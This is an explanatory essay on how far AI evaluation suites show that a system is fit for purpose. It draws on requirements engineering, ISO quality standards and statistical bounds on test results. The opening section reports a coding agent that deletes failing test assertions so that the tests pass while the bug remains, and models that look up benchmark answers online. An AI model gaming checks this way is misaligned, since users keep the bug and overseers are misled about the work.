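# What evaluation suites can and cannot establish about an AI system's fitness for purpose

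## What it means for an AI system to be fit for purpose

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks for an AI system, the set-up in which the system attempts them, and a rule for scoring the results. Developers use suites to decide whether a system is ready for release, and buyers use the scores to decide whether to trust it with a job. A system can score well and still be unfit for the job. For example, a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs software by itself) may delete failing test assertions instead of fixing the bug, so that every remaining test passes but the user still has the bug. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, lists this and looking up the answers online among the ways models score highly without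 solving the task.

A system is fit for purpose when it meets the needs of particular users, for a particular task, in the conditions where they will use it. The evaluators' guide covers how to choose, run and debug an evaluation, but not how to interpret the results. Most of the vocabulary for describing what a good score implies about fitness comes from software engineering, where engineers distinguished between "works as specified" and "works for the customer" long before language models existed.

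### The parts of an evaluation suite

Suppose a housing association wants an AI agent to handle tenants' repair requests by logging each job in a database and booking a visit. One **task** in the evaluation suite is a message from an invented tenant whose kitchen tap has dripped since Sunday and who is home on weekdays after four. The task's success condition is that the database contains one new job, at the right address, under "plumbing", in a free slot after four on a weekday.

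The **set-up** is everything the agent has to work with: a copy of the database with invented tenants, a calendar, tools for reading and changing both, instructions and a time limit. It also includes the software around the model, which feeds it inputs and carries out its tool calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this software the agent harness and points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and model together. The score therefore applies to the pair, and the same model might do better or worse in a different product.

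Each attempt at the task is a trial. The agent reads the message, checks the calendar, writes to the database and tells the tenant that a plumber will come on Thursday at half past four. The full record of these steps is the transcript, and the state of the database afterwards is the outcome. Anthropic distinguishes the two because a flight-booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. The **grader**, which decides whether an answer passes, should therefore check whichever of the two shows whether the task succeeded. In the tap example, the grader is a small program that opens the database, counts the new jobs and compares their fields. Other graders are people, or models that follow a rubric (a written list of scoring levels with criteria for each).

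Outputs vary between runs, so evaluators usually run several trials per task. The agent might pass the tap task in four trials out of five, for example. Five trials on each of 200 such tasks make 1,000 trials, and if 910 pass, the **summary score** is 91%. This score doesn't show how the 90 failures are distributed. They could be scattered across many tasks, or they could include every trial of the seventeen tasks in which a tenant reports a smell of gas.

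Even the choice of summary depends on what the system is for. Anthropic describes two common measures: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k  and  pass^k = *p*^k.

If *p* = 0.8 for the tap task, then over three attempts the first measure is 99.2% and the second is 51.2%. The first would matter if staff could review three drafts and keep the best. But each tenant sends one message and expects a plumber, and the agent has about a one in two chance of serving three tenants in a row correctly.

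Guides use different terms for the same things. Anthropic uses "task" for what the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls a "test item", and the Network uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks, which others call a "benchmark". In the narrower sense, a benchmark is a suite that many developers share to compare systems. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for this kind of testing as "only beginning to emerge".

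### Building the product right, and building the right product

A **requirement** is a condition in the world that the users need the system to bring about. The tenant wants a plumber to come when somebody is home and mend the tap, and has no interest in database records. A **specification** states how the system itself must behave, so that someone can check whether it does. The specification here is that the system must write one job with these fields for each request. **Correctness** is agreement between the system's behaviour and its specification.

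The specification covers only what the agent can access. Whether the tap gets repaired also depends on whether the plumbers read the database and whether the calendar matches their actual hours. Requirements engineers express this dependence as a formula. If the plumbers stopped using the calendar last month, the agent can fully meet its specification without any plumber coming to repair the tap.

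In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm used two questions to distinguish verification from validation. **Verification** checks a system against its specification ("Are we building the product right?"), and **validation** checks that it meets the need it was built for ("Are we building the right product?"). A system can pass verification and fail validation when its specification doesn't capture that need. Not everyone uses "validation" this way. Some software standards define it as a check against "specified requirements", which is close to Boehm's verification, and machine-learning engineers call a portion of held-back data a "validation set". Construct validity is a separate concept, the degree to which a test measures the ability or property that its makers say it measures.

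Running a suite is mostly verification, because the tasks and the grader amount to a specification, whether or not anybody wrote a separate one. Anthropic counts this as a benefit, since two engineers can read the same document and disagree about the edge cases, and a suite resolves the ambiguity. The suite gives the team a single reading, but it doesn't establish whether that reading matches what the tenants need.

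A better case for suites as validation rests on where their tasks come from. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and looking for more in the bug tracker and the support queue. A suite built this way carries information about users' needs, but less about people who gave up without complaining or problems that nobody has run into yet.

A system can also fail a test task while serving the user well. On a flight-booking task from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written but, by Anthropic's account, came up with a better solution for the user. An airline that wrote its policy to prevent such bookings might well agree that the model failed.

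A verdict of "fit" means little without a named user and a named purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool. One firm may care most about recall, because it must not miss strong candidates, while another cares about precision, because it wants to filter out unqualified ones. The same tool with the same test results could suit the first firm and be useless to the second.

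### Quality models in the international standards

Correctness is one quality among many, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish lists of the others. Their current list for products, the second edition of ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2023), has nine characteristics.

The first is functional suitability, which is whether the product's functions meet the stated and implied needs of its intended users. The word "implied" is important because it includes needs that nobody wrote down. Functional suitability has three parts. Completeness means that the functions cover all the specified tasks and the users' objectives. Appropriateness means that the functions help people get the task done without unnecessary steps. What the standard calls "functional correctness" means that the results are accurate, which is slightly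 different from agreeing with a specification, and it is only one of the three parts.

The other eight, which arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a summary by a software-architecture project, sets out briefly, are:

- performance efficiency (speed and use of resources)
- compatibility (working alongside other products and exchanging information with them)
- interaction capability (exchanging information with users through the interface)
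- reliability (performing as specified for a stated period)
- security (protecting data and controlling access to it)
- maintainability (how effectively and efficiently the maintainers can modify the product)
- flexibility (adapting to other hardware, software or surroundings)
- safety (avoiding harm to people, property or the environment)

The tap task tests functional correctness and, through its time limit, a little performance efficiency. It does not test most of the other qualities.

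According to its foreword, the new edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) replaces the 2011 edition's usability with interaction capability and its portability with flexibility, and adds safety. The first change makes sense in light of a separate standard, ISO 9241-11 (ISO, 2018), which defines **usability** as the extent to which specified users can achieve specified goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a specified context of use. Usability in this sense is an outcome of use and "not an attribute of a product". The repair agent may be usable for a tenant at a desk and close to unusable for one with a cracked phone and little English, even though the software is the same. Interaction capability is an attribute of the product itself, and ISO/IEC calls it a prerequisite for usability.

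Anthropic's guide is about automated evaluations that a team can run without real users. Under ISO's definition, such a suite can't measure usability. At best, it measures features of the product that contribute to usability. Some benchmarks, including τ²-bench, use a second model to play the customer. This helps, but someone still has to show that the simulated customers behave enough like real ones, and it is unclear what would count as a simulated customer's satisfaction.

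The nearest equivalent to fitness for purpose in the ISO/IEC standards is quality-in-use. ISO/IEC 25019 (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines it as the extent to which a system, in a specified context of use, satisfies or exceeds its stakeholders' needs to achieve beneficial goals. The context covers the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their environment, including its social and organizational aspects. The stakeholders include people who are affected by the system but never use it.

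arc42's *ISO/IEC 25019* lists the three characteristics of this model. Beneficialness includes usability and accessibility. Freedom from risk covers money, health, life, society and the environment. Acceptability is about how favourably people respond to the system, including whether they have grounds to trust it. According to ISO/IEC, a change in the context of use also changes the effect on stakeholders, and so anyone who moves a product into a new context has to specify that context afresh. A finding of good quality-in-use therefore doesn't travel with the product.

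ISO/IEC 25059, first published in June 2023, is an extension for AI systems. The European version, ISO/IEC (2024), reproduces it without changes. The standard adds five sub-characteristics to the product model: functional adaptability, user controllability, robustness, transparency and intervenability. Intervenability means that an operator can step in quickly enough to prevent harm. The standard also adds transparency and the mitigation of societal and ethical risks to the quality-in-use model.

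ISO lists a second edition as still under development, and the vote on the draft closed in March 2026. That draft, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), adds environmental sustainability and a separate model for AI services. It also notes, under functional correctness, that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". If so, correctness is a matter of degree, and the buyer has to decide how much error, and of what kind, is acceptable for the job. The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its level of correctness "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tasks could confirm.

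The table in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* lists AI-specific additions to five of the nine characteristics. Maintainability isn't one of the five, so its general definition has to serve for AI systems too.

### Correctness, usability and maintainability compared

**Maintainability** is how easily people can correct, adapt and extend something later. For an AI system, it applies both to the system itself and to the work it produces, such as code written by a coding agent.

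| Quality | Question | Relative to whom | Over what time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the system behave as its specification demands? | Whoever wrote the specification | At the time of the check |
| Usability | Do these people reach their goals with it, at reasonable effort and with satisfaction? | Particular users, with particular goals, in a particular context | While people learn it, use it and come back to it |
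| Maintainability | How easily can someone correct, adapt or extend it? | The people who will make the changes | The rest of its working life |

A system can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose the housing association asks a coding agent for a small program that calculates how much of a deposit to return when a tenant leaves, and gets one of three results.

The first program is correct, since it returns the right sum for every case in the specification. But it is hard to use, because staff have to enter dates as the number of days since January 1, 1970, and most of them mistype the number or give up. It is also hard to maintain, because the code is a single 3,000-line function that repeats this year's interest rate in forty places.

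The second program's code is as bad as the first's, but staff type a name, get the right refund in under a minute and like using it. The specification also required a log of each calculation, in the format of an archive that the association has since closed. The program writes no log, so it is incorrect, but no user is worse off.

The third program has short modules, clear names and sensible tests. But it applies last year's interest rate, which is set on one labelled line, and displays its results as raw data that the staff can't read. A programmer could fix both problems in an afternoon, but until then the program is wrong and nobody can use it.

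A pass-or-fail suite that follows the specification would pass the first program and fail the other two. Over five years the association would probably be happiest with the third. ISO counts effectiveness, including accuracy, as part of usability, so a pleasant program like the second would be less usable if it gave staff the wrong refunds.

Evaluation suites can measure some qualities beyond correctness. Anthropic suggests adding code-quality rules and model graders with rubrics to the usual tests for coding agents. It also describes how Descript, a video-editing company, built its evaluations around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. The third is by far the hardest to grade automatically. Descript uses a model to grade it against the product team's criteria, and people periodically check the grading.

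Getting from a passed suite to a claim of fitness takes several steps. The specification has to capture the purpose, and the tasks have to represent the work users will bring. The grader has to accept only what the customer would accept. The system has to behave in use as it did under test, and people have to achieve what they need with its output. All of this has to remain true as the system and its surroundings change. An assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, is one way to set out these steps so that others can check them.

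## Why a system can meet its specification and fail its purpose

The repair agent from the tap example can log every job correctly even if no plumber comes. In "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997), the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out what else must be true for a system that meets its specification to serve its purpose. Zave has summed up the paper's message by writing that, for requirements, the environment is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

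### From specification to purpose

Jackson and Zave write R for the requirement, which is about the world, and S for the specification, which can mention only events that the machine can sense or cause at its boundary with the world. Domain knowledge, K, is what the designers believe to be true of the world regardless of the machine. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page with definitions from the 1997 paper, puts K in the indicative mood and R and S in the optative, the mood of wishes. R can therefore be the wrong thing to wish for, but it can't be false in the way K can.

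The design is justified only if K and S together entail R:

K, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows by deduction from the statements on its left. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that the deduction must use no other knowledge of the environment. Every assumption behind the design then has to appear in K, where someone can check it. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, also requires the statements to be consistent with each other, since a contradictory K would entail any R.

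For some requirements, no specification is sufficient. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. The buttons and sensors in an ordinary lift can't distinguish between passengers, so no program can meet the requirement without additional equipment.

### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

After an airliner touches down, its engines can direct their thrust forwards to slow it. Reverse thrust in the air is extremely dangerous, so the control software has to block it in flight, but the software can't directly sense that the aircraft is on a runway. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, retells an example of Jackson's in which the software relies on sensors that send pulses when the wheels turn. Slightly reworded, it goes:

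- R: Reverse thrust is available if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.
- S: The software makes reverse thrust available if and only if the wheel pulses are on.
- K1: The pulses are on if and only if the wheels are turning.
- K2: The wheels are turning if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

Reverse thrust is available exactly when the pulses are on (S). The pulses are on exactly when the wheels are turning (K1), and the wheels are turning exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway (K2). Together these imply R, that reverse thrust is available exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway.

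If the tyres ride up on a film of water on a wet runway, the wheels don't turn and K2 is false. The software receives no pulses, so it blocks reverse thrust, as S requires, just when the pilots need it. If the wheels somehow turned in flight, the software would allow reverse thrust in the air and still meet S. A tester who switches the pulses on and off and watches the response would pass the software every time, because this test doesn't check whether the pulses correctly indicate that the plane is on the runway.

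Easterbrook's version of R limits reverse thrust to when the aircraft is rolling along the runway. Read literally, this forbids reverse thrust in the air but never requires it to be available on the ground, so software that blocked it permanently would comply. The "if and only if" above also requires it to be available while the aircraft is rolling, when the pilots need it to stop.

Easterbrook and van Lamsweerde both connect the example with the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw on September 14, 1993. However, the textbook version of the mechanism is wrong. On that aircraft, reverse thrust depended on the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs being compressed, and wheel speed mattered only for other parts of the braking system. The false assumption was that both shock absorbers are compressed whenever the aircraft has landed.

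The crew had banked to the right against a crosswind, and the right leg registered contact 770 metres along the runway. The left leg didn't register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then the aircraft's logic blocked reverse thrust and the ground spoilers (panels on the wings that help to slow the aircraft), and the crew couldn't override it. The aircraft couldn't stop in the remaining 1,275 metres. It ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment, and two people died. The main cause was the crew's decision to land fast, with a tailwind well over the limit, when they could still have abandoned the landing. But the braking logic made things worse while working as designed.

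### A benefits assistant in the same form

Suppose the housing association also wants an AI assistant to answer tenants' questions about a heating allowance, which a public benefits office pays to low-income households.

- R: A tenant who asks about the allowance goes on to claim it if and only if they are entitled to it.
- S: The assistant tells the tenant to claim if and only if the facts in the tenant's messages meet the conditions in the rules document that the developers loaded.
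- K1: The document contains the rules that the benefits office currently applies.
- K2: The tenant's messages give the relevant facts fully and accurately.
- K3: Tenants claim if the assistant tells them to, and not otherwise.

K1 and K2 together imply that a tenant is entitled exactly when the facts in their messages meet the conditions in the document. S implies that the assistant tells tenants to claim in exactly these cases, and K3 implies that they claim in exactly these cases. The developers invent 300 messages, work out the right answers from the document, and find that the assistant answers all 300 correctly.

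Any part of K may still be false. Perhaps the office raised the income limit in October, but the document dates from June. Tenants just above the old limit now wrongly get a "no", and the suite can't detect the error because its expected answers come from the same document. Or a tenant may include a lodger's wages in the household income, although the rules exclude lodgers. Another tenant may get a "yes" but give up on claiming because the form is fourteen pages long.

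The assumptions behind a specification can be true in one place and false in another. Easterbrook describes a door that unlocks for anyone with a valid password, on the assumption that authorised people remember their passwords and don't share them. The same software, built to the same specification, may work well in an office and fail completely in a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them.

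The requirement, R, may be misstated. Suppose the manager who ordered the assistant wrote it as "fewer tenants phone us about the allowance". The number of calls halves, partly because tenants who were wrongly told "no" see no point in calling. The system has met both the specification, S, and R as written, while those tenants are losing money.

R may also be incomplete. Suppose the allowance counts as income for a separate rent rebate, so some tenants who claim it lose more in rebate than they gain. R does not include the requirement that claiming should leave a tenant better off. The assistant correctly tells these tenants to claim, and they end up £12 a month poorer.

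Some of these faults are easier to discover than others. If K is false, R fails, and the association could find out by checking who had claimed. If R itself is wrong or incomplete, the same check would show success, and someone would have to talk to the tenants or look at their bank balances to discover the fault.

### Dijkstra's firewall and Jackson's reply

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who championed mathematical proofs of programs, wanted a strict separation between a program's specification and everything beyond it. His *A position paper on Software Reliability* starts with two kinds of tool. People learn to use a hammer by using it, because they can vary only a few things about the swing and a slightly different swing gives a slightly different result. A mathematical theorem is safe to use only if the user knows under which conditions it allows which conclusion. Dijkstra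 groups programs with theorems because a program's input is typically a string of characters, and the intended result rarely changes smoothly as the string changes. A user can therefore rely only on the program's stated properties, which make up its specification.

The specification then serves as a "logical firewall" between the user and the programmer. The programmer is to blame if the program violates a clear specification, but not if it meets the specification and is still useless for the job. Mathematics can settle, at least in principle, whether a program meets its specification. Dijkstra thinks it is too vague a question for science whether a tool that meets its specification is pleasant to use in some ill-understood environment. He refuses to call either question more important, but he thinks scientists are right to stick to correctness and may regard time spent on pleasantness as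 wasted. By 1989 he at least allowed that pleasantness had its own methods. In a passage that Jackson quotes in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, he assigns pleasantness to "psychology and experimentation" and correctness to "symbol manipulation".

Jackson doesn't think the firewall holds even for pure mathematics. A programmer who has never heard of prime numbers can't write a program to print the first thousand of them, so the specification relies on knowledge from the other side of the firewall. Systems that act on the physical world are harder still to separate from it. If one part of a program opens a valve and another part reacts to the rise in pressure, the two parts have interacted through the world, and a description of the software alone would leave out that interaction. Jackson concludes that the behaviour of such software can't be cleanly and formally separated from the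 behaviour of the world. He would judge a radiotherapy machine by whether patients get the prescribed doses in the right places, which nobody can find out by examining the software.

Dijkstra is right that a question with a definite answer is useful. A result of 300 out of 300 is meaningful only because the developers fixed the expected answers beforehand. Jackson himself relied on a kind of firewall in 1997, when he wrote that a specification in principle lets programmers reason about their software without mentioning the environment or the customer's requirement.

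Dijkstra's division covers whether the program meets S and whether the result is any good in practice, but it omits whether K and S entail R. Easterbrook points out that this question also has an objective answer if someone writes K and R precisely enough, although engineers usually check the entailment by hand, if at all. So part of what Dijkstra set aside as unscientific is ordinary logic. Proving the entailment still doesn't show that K and R are right, and on that question I would side with Jackson.

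 A programmer who never looks past S has no chance to notice that the wheels may not turn.

### Errors of conclusion, and correctness for users

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains a related distinction that Alan Turing drew in 1950. An error of functioning happens when a faulty machine fails to carry out its instructions, and an error of conclusion happens when the machine carries them out properly but doesn't accomplish the task people wanted done. Correctly implementing a specification that doesn't express what users require is one way to cause an error of conclusion.

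A faulty memory chip that garbles the assistant's answer causes an error of functioning, whereas a "no" based on June's rules is an error of conclusion. Nearly all the mistakes that language models make are errors of conclusion. When a model invents a benefit that doesn't exist, the chips have normally done the calculations correctly. Evidence that the machinery runs properly therefore does little to help a buyer judge whether the answers are good.

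Dijkstra would call the assistant correct and blame the specification. Buda and Primiero (2023), in *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts*, propose a pragmatic notion of correctness that depends heavily on which users one has in mind. Users have their own standards for a system, and these may compete with the specification. The paper uses "user" very broadly, to include end users, owners, publishers, policy makers, designers, developers and even compilers, as well as the people who label the data for systems that learn from it. The specification becomes a collection of what all these users require and is no longer the only authority.

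Pragmatic correctness fits the way software develops. Buda and Primiero describe people who use a spreadsheet as a colouring book, filling in cells to make pictures, until the manufacturer sees a market and adds the feature to the specification of the next release. But pragmatic correctness also allows the assistant's "no" to be correct for the association, which approved the document, and incorrect for the tenant, so a tester who needs a verdict has to choose between them. If "correctness" means agreement with the specification and "fitness" covers the users' needs, the disagreement is just as visible, and the tester can still reach a verdict on correctness.

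### When the test suite becomes the specification

The specification for the wheel pulses takes one line, but nobody can write a complete one for an assistant that accepts any message in any wording. Jackson (1997) saw no fundamental difficulty in formal specifications because the boundary between machine and world is sharp. People may argue about whether one car hit another, but not about whether someone pressed a key. For a language model, the boundary is a conversation. It is clear which characters were exchanged, but S has to refer to what they mean, and "my partner stays here most of the week" may or may not describe a household of two. The vagueness that Jackson could keep on the world's side of the boundary is therefore also in S.

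Developers train a model on examples, and Buda and Primiero describe how this changes the standard for a system that sorts items into categories. The system is meant to give an item a label if the label is true of it, but its procedure may be closer to giving the item the label that enough similar items have in the data. The two give different labels when the people who labelled the data were biased or mistaken. In their example, a system that classifies people as male or female systematically misjudges a girl whose looks don't match the labellers' idea of femininity. If the same labellers prepared the test set, some of these misjudgements would count as passes.

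The evaluation suite then often becomes the specification in practice. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that something is a specification when it has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a system doesn't match its specification, people change the system, whereas they would correct a mere description to fit the system. A suite has this authority when developers respond to a failed test by adjusting the model or its instructions until the test passes. Sometimes they decide instead that the test was wrong and change it, as they might for the agent that found a better flight through a loophole. To decide that, they must rely on some idea of what users need that isn't in the suite.

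A suite is an odd specification because it leaves a system's behavior on nearly all inputs unspecified. The rule about wheel pulses covers every landing, including those nobody tests, whereas the assistant's suite covers only 300 messages. A program that stored the 300 expected answers and gave an irrelevant reply to every other message would fully meet the suite's specification. When S is a suite, it entails R only if K includes the large assumption that a system which handles these 300 messages well will also handle the messages tenants actually send.

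A language model fits uncomfortably into Dijkstra's comparison of hammers and theorems. Like his programs, it takes strings of characters, and a small change of wording can change its answer. But it comes without a full set of stated properties, so people learn to use it from experience, as they would a hammer.

### Whose purpose counts

The R in the benefits example reflects the tenants' interests. The association's managers may mostly want fewer phone calls, the benefits office fewer bad claims, and the developer a product it can sell to forty other landlords. Each of these aims would give a different R, and the same assistant could satisfy one and fail another.

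The EU AI Act (2024) defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Including sales material is sensible, because a developer who advertises that the assistant "gets tenants every pound they are owed" can't easily rely on a narrower description in the manual.

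The Act also recognises "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must also test against predefined metrics and thresholds that suit the intended purpose. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. An assistant that gives tenants general information probably isn't one of them. But tenants will type in their circumstances and treat the reply as a decision. Any provider could foresee that, since it is the obvious thing for a tenant to do.

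A general-purpose model has no single purpose of this kind. The Act defines such a model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The provider has to document the tasks the model is meant for and the types of system that can incorporate it, but a list of tasks doesn't specify who needs what, or in which circumstances. Nobody can ask whether K and S entail R until someone builds the model into a product for particular people, because until then there is no R. By that point, those who know the tenants have limited control over the model, which is mostly controlled by people who have never heard of the heating allowance. The Act partly addresses this problem by giving the provider's duties to any company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The responsibility then falls on someone who at least knows the new purpose.

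### Writing a better specification

An engineer might answer that all these cases involve bad specifications, and that we only need to write better ones. This is a strong objection, because most of the failures above are easy to fix once noticed, and engineers have methods for noticing them.

Van Lamsweerde gives the example of a car whose software should release the handbrake when the driver wants to set off. The software can't sense what the driver wants. The designers reason that a driver who wants to leave presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed, so they specify that the handbrake releases when the engine speed rises. To test this reasoning, an engineer negates one of its assumptions and looks for anything that could make the negation true. The air conditioning, for instance, raises the engine speed when it starts, even if nobody has touched the accelerator, so on a hot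 day the handbrake might release when the driver has no intention of leaving. The designers can then add an exception for the air conditioning or give the driver a separate button.

This only works for causes that somebody thinks of. Jackson (1997) argues that any general statement about the environment may have unlimited exceptions, because there is no limit to what could be relevant to it. Easterbrook likewise expects every specification to be imperfect. Analysts can reduce the risk of a serious omission but cannot eliminate it, and for many systems a detailed formal specification would cost more than it is worth.

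People also change their behaviour in response to the system. If tenants learn that mentioning a lodger tends to produce a "no", some of them will stop mentioning lodgers. The assumption that tenants give full and accurate facts may have been roughly true at launch, but it will then be false. A specification that was good enough at first may therefore become inadequate within months, even if the software hasn't changed.

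Somebody also has to recognise that a new specification is better than the old one, which takes knowledge of benefits and tenants that skill in writing specifications doesn't provide. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of published research, describes the validation of requirements as highly dependent on such knowledge. Even with a perfect S, developers of a learned system can put it into the model's instructions or training, but they can't derive the model from it step by step as a programmer can derive code. They still have to check whether the model follows it, and for that they usually go back to a finite set of tests.

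Some problems are also easier to solve by changing the world than by changing S. The benefits office could agree to send the association every rule change before it takes effect, and one employee could be responsible for updating both the document and the suite's expected answers. Van Lamsweerde calls assumptions about what people will do "expectations" and notes that they may need written procedures. If that employee leaves and nobody replaces them, the assistant will still meet its specification even when a rule change makes its answers wrong.

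## How much a sample of passed tests can show

Suppose the rules document in the benefits example is up to date, the expected answers match what tenants need, and the grader makes no mistakes. The assistant answers all 300 test messages correctly. Over the next few years, tenants will send it many thousands of other messages, and the association wants to know how many of those the assistant will get wrong.

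Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, wrote that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never "their absence". His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but testing all 2^54 possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of these multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Dijkstra concluded that engineers have to reason from a mechanism's internal structure. This approach is little help with a language model, because nobody can yet use the billions of numbers that make up the model to prove that its benefits advice will be good.

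The dictum also applies to the assistant, which might fail on message 301. But the association doesn't need a guarantee of no errors, and its own staff have never given it one. It needs to know whether the assistant errs once in 50 messages or once in 5,000, and a random sample of passes gives evidence about that rate.

### The bound from a clean run

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant fails on a message picked at random from those that tenants send. The probability that it passes *n* independent messages in a row is (1 − *p*)^n. If *p* were 1%, it would pass 300 in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make this even less likely. So either the failure rate is below about 1%, or the developers got a result that had less than a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

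To get a general rule, set the probability of a clean run to 5% and solve for *p*:

(1 − *p*)^n = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, which is close when *p* is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this formula to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a complication they have never seen doesn't happen. The formula works well once *n* is above about 30.

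Claiming a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. Supporting a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 consecutive passes, and less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so 299 passes out of 300 support a failure rate below 1.6%. These figures use the conventional 95% confidence level. A buyer who wants 99% confidence would use 4.6/*n* for a run with no failures.

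Most suites produce a mixture of passes and failures. For a score *s* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. If a rival scores 83% on a different 500 tasks, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.8 points, so the rival's lead could easily be due to chance. Giving both systems the same tasks and comparing the results task by task usually narrows this margin. Halving it by adding tasks alone takes four times as many.

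A score's margin of error also depends on what the score estimates. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the benchmark) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for chance in which questions the benchmark includes. Among the 22 models NIST analysed, some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer almost always cares about generalized accuracy, because tenants will ask questions that are not in the benchmark.

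### What the formulas assume

Either formula describes the assistant in use only if the tests are a random sample of tenants' messages, the trials are independent, and the system stays the same. AI evaluation suites often violate all three assumptions.

The **operational profile** of a system is the kinds of input it meets in use and how often each occurs. Suppose the assistant gets 99% of simple messages right, but only 70% of messages from tenants with lodgers. If 5% of the test messages mention a lodger, the suite will show an error rate of about 2.5%. If 20% of the real messages do, the same software will have an error rate of 6.8% in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn that a product's reliability is specific to its environment, and that nobody knows how to test in one environment and predict reliability in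 another. They also cite industrial projects whose testers sampled realistic inputs and whose predictions held up in later use, so it is sometimes reasonable to assume that test inputs represent real ones.

Hand-picked tasks are not a random sample. Tasks from real failures, which Anthropic recommends, help testers find bugs, but the pass rate on them doesn't estimate anything tenants will experience and could be far too low or far too high. Having a model write the tasks makes the suite bigger without making it representative. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that a model may produce too many tasks of some types or difficulties, and that graders can still agree perfectly on the results.

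The trials are often related as well. Perhaps the developers wrote 30 messages and reworded each ten times. If the assistant misunderstands one of the originals, it will probably fail most of the rewordings too. In the worst case, the 300 passes provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Running the same task repeatedly creates a similar problem. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average score. With *M* tasks and *N* runs of each, the variance of the average is

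(*τ*² + *w*/*N*)/*M*,

where *τ*² measures how much the true success rate differs between tasks, and *w* is the average variance of a single run on a given task. More runs shrink only the second term. For example, suppose an agent always passes 60% of the tasks in some large population and has an even chance on each of the rest, so that its average is 80%. Then *τ*² is 0.06 and *w* is 0.1. A budget of 1,000 runs gives a margin of 5.2 points if the evaluators spend it on 100 tasks with ten runs each, but 2.5 points if they spend it on 1,000 different tasks. Even unlimited runs of the same 100 tasks would leave a margin of 4.8 points. Milletarì and Kundu add that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

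The assumption that the system stays the same no longer holds if someone changes the model or its instructions after the test, even to fix a bug. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the fix. If a system passes on 299 of 300 messages, and the team repairs the failure and reruns only that message, the team can't claim the bound for 300 clean passes.

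A language model's answers to the same message vary between runs, even if nobody changes anything. A pass on one message is therefore weak evidence about how the model will answer the next tenant who sends it. The 3/*n* bound still holds, since *p* can average over the randomness in both the model and the messages.

Results also vary with choices that most error bars leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists the wording of the prompt, the judge model and the temperature, which controls how random the output is. More data makes this problem worse, because the interval narrows around the result for one set-up and becomes more likely to exclude the result that a slightly different set-up would give.

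### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

An average score doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time. Imagine an erratic assistant that has an 80% chance of passing any task, and a steady one that always passes 80% of the tasks and always fails the others. Over ten attempts at each task, they would perform as follows:

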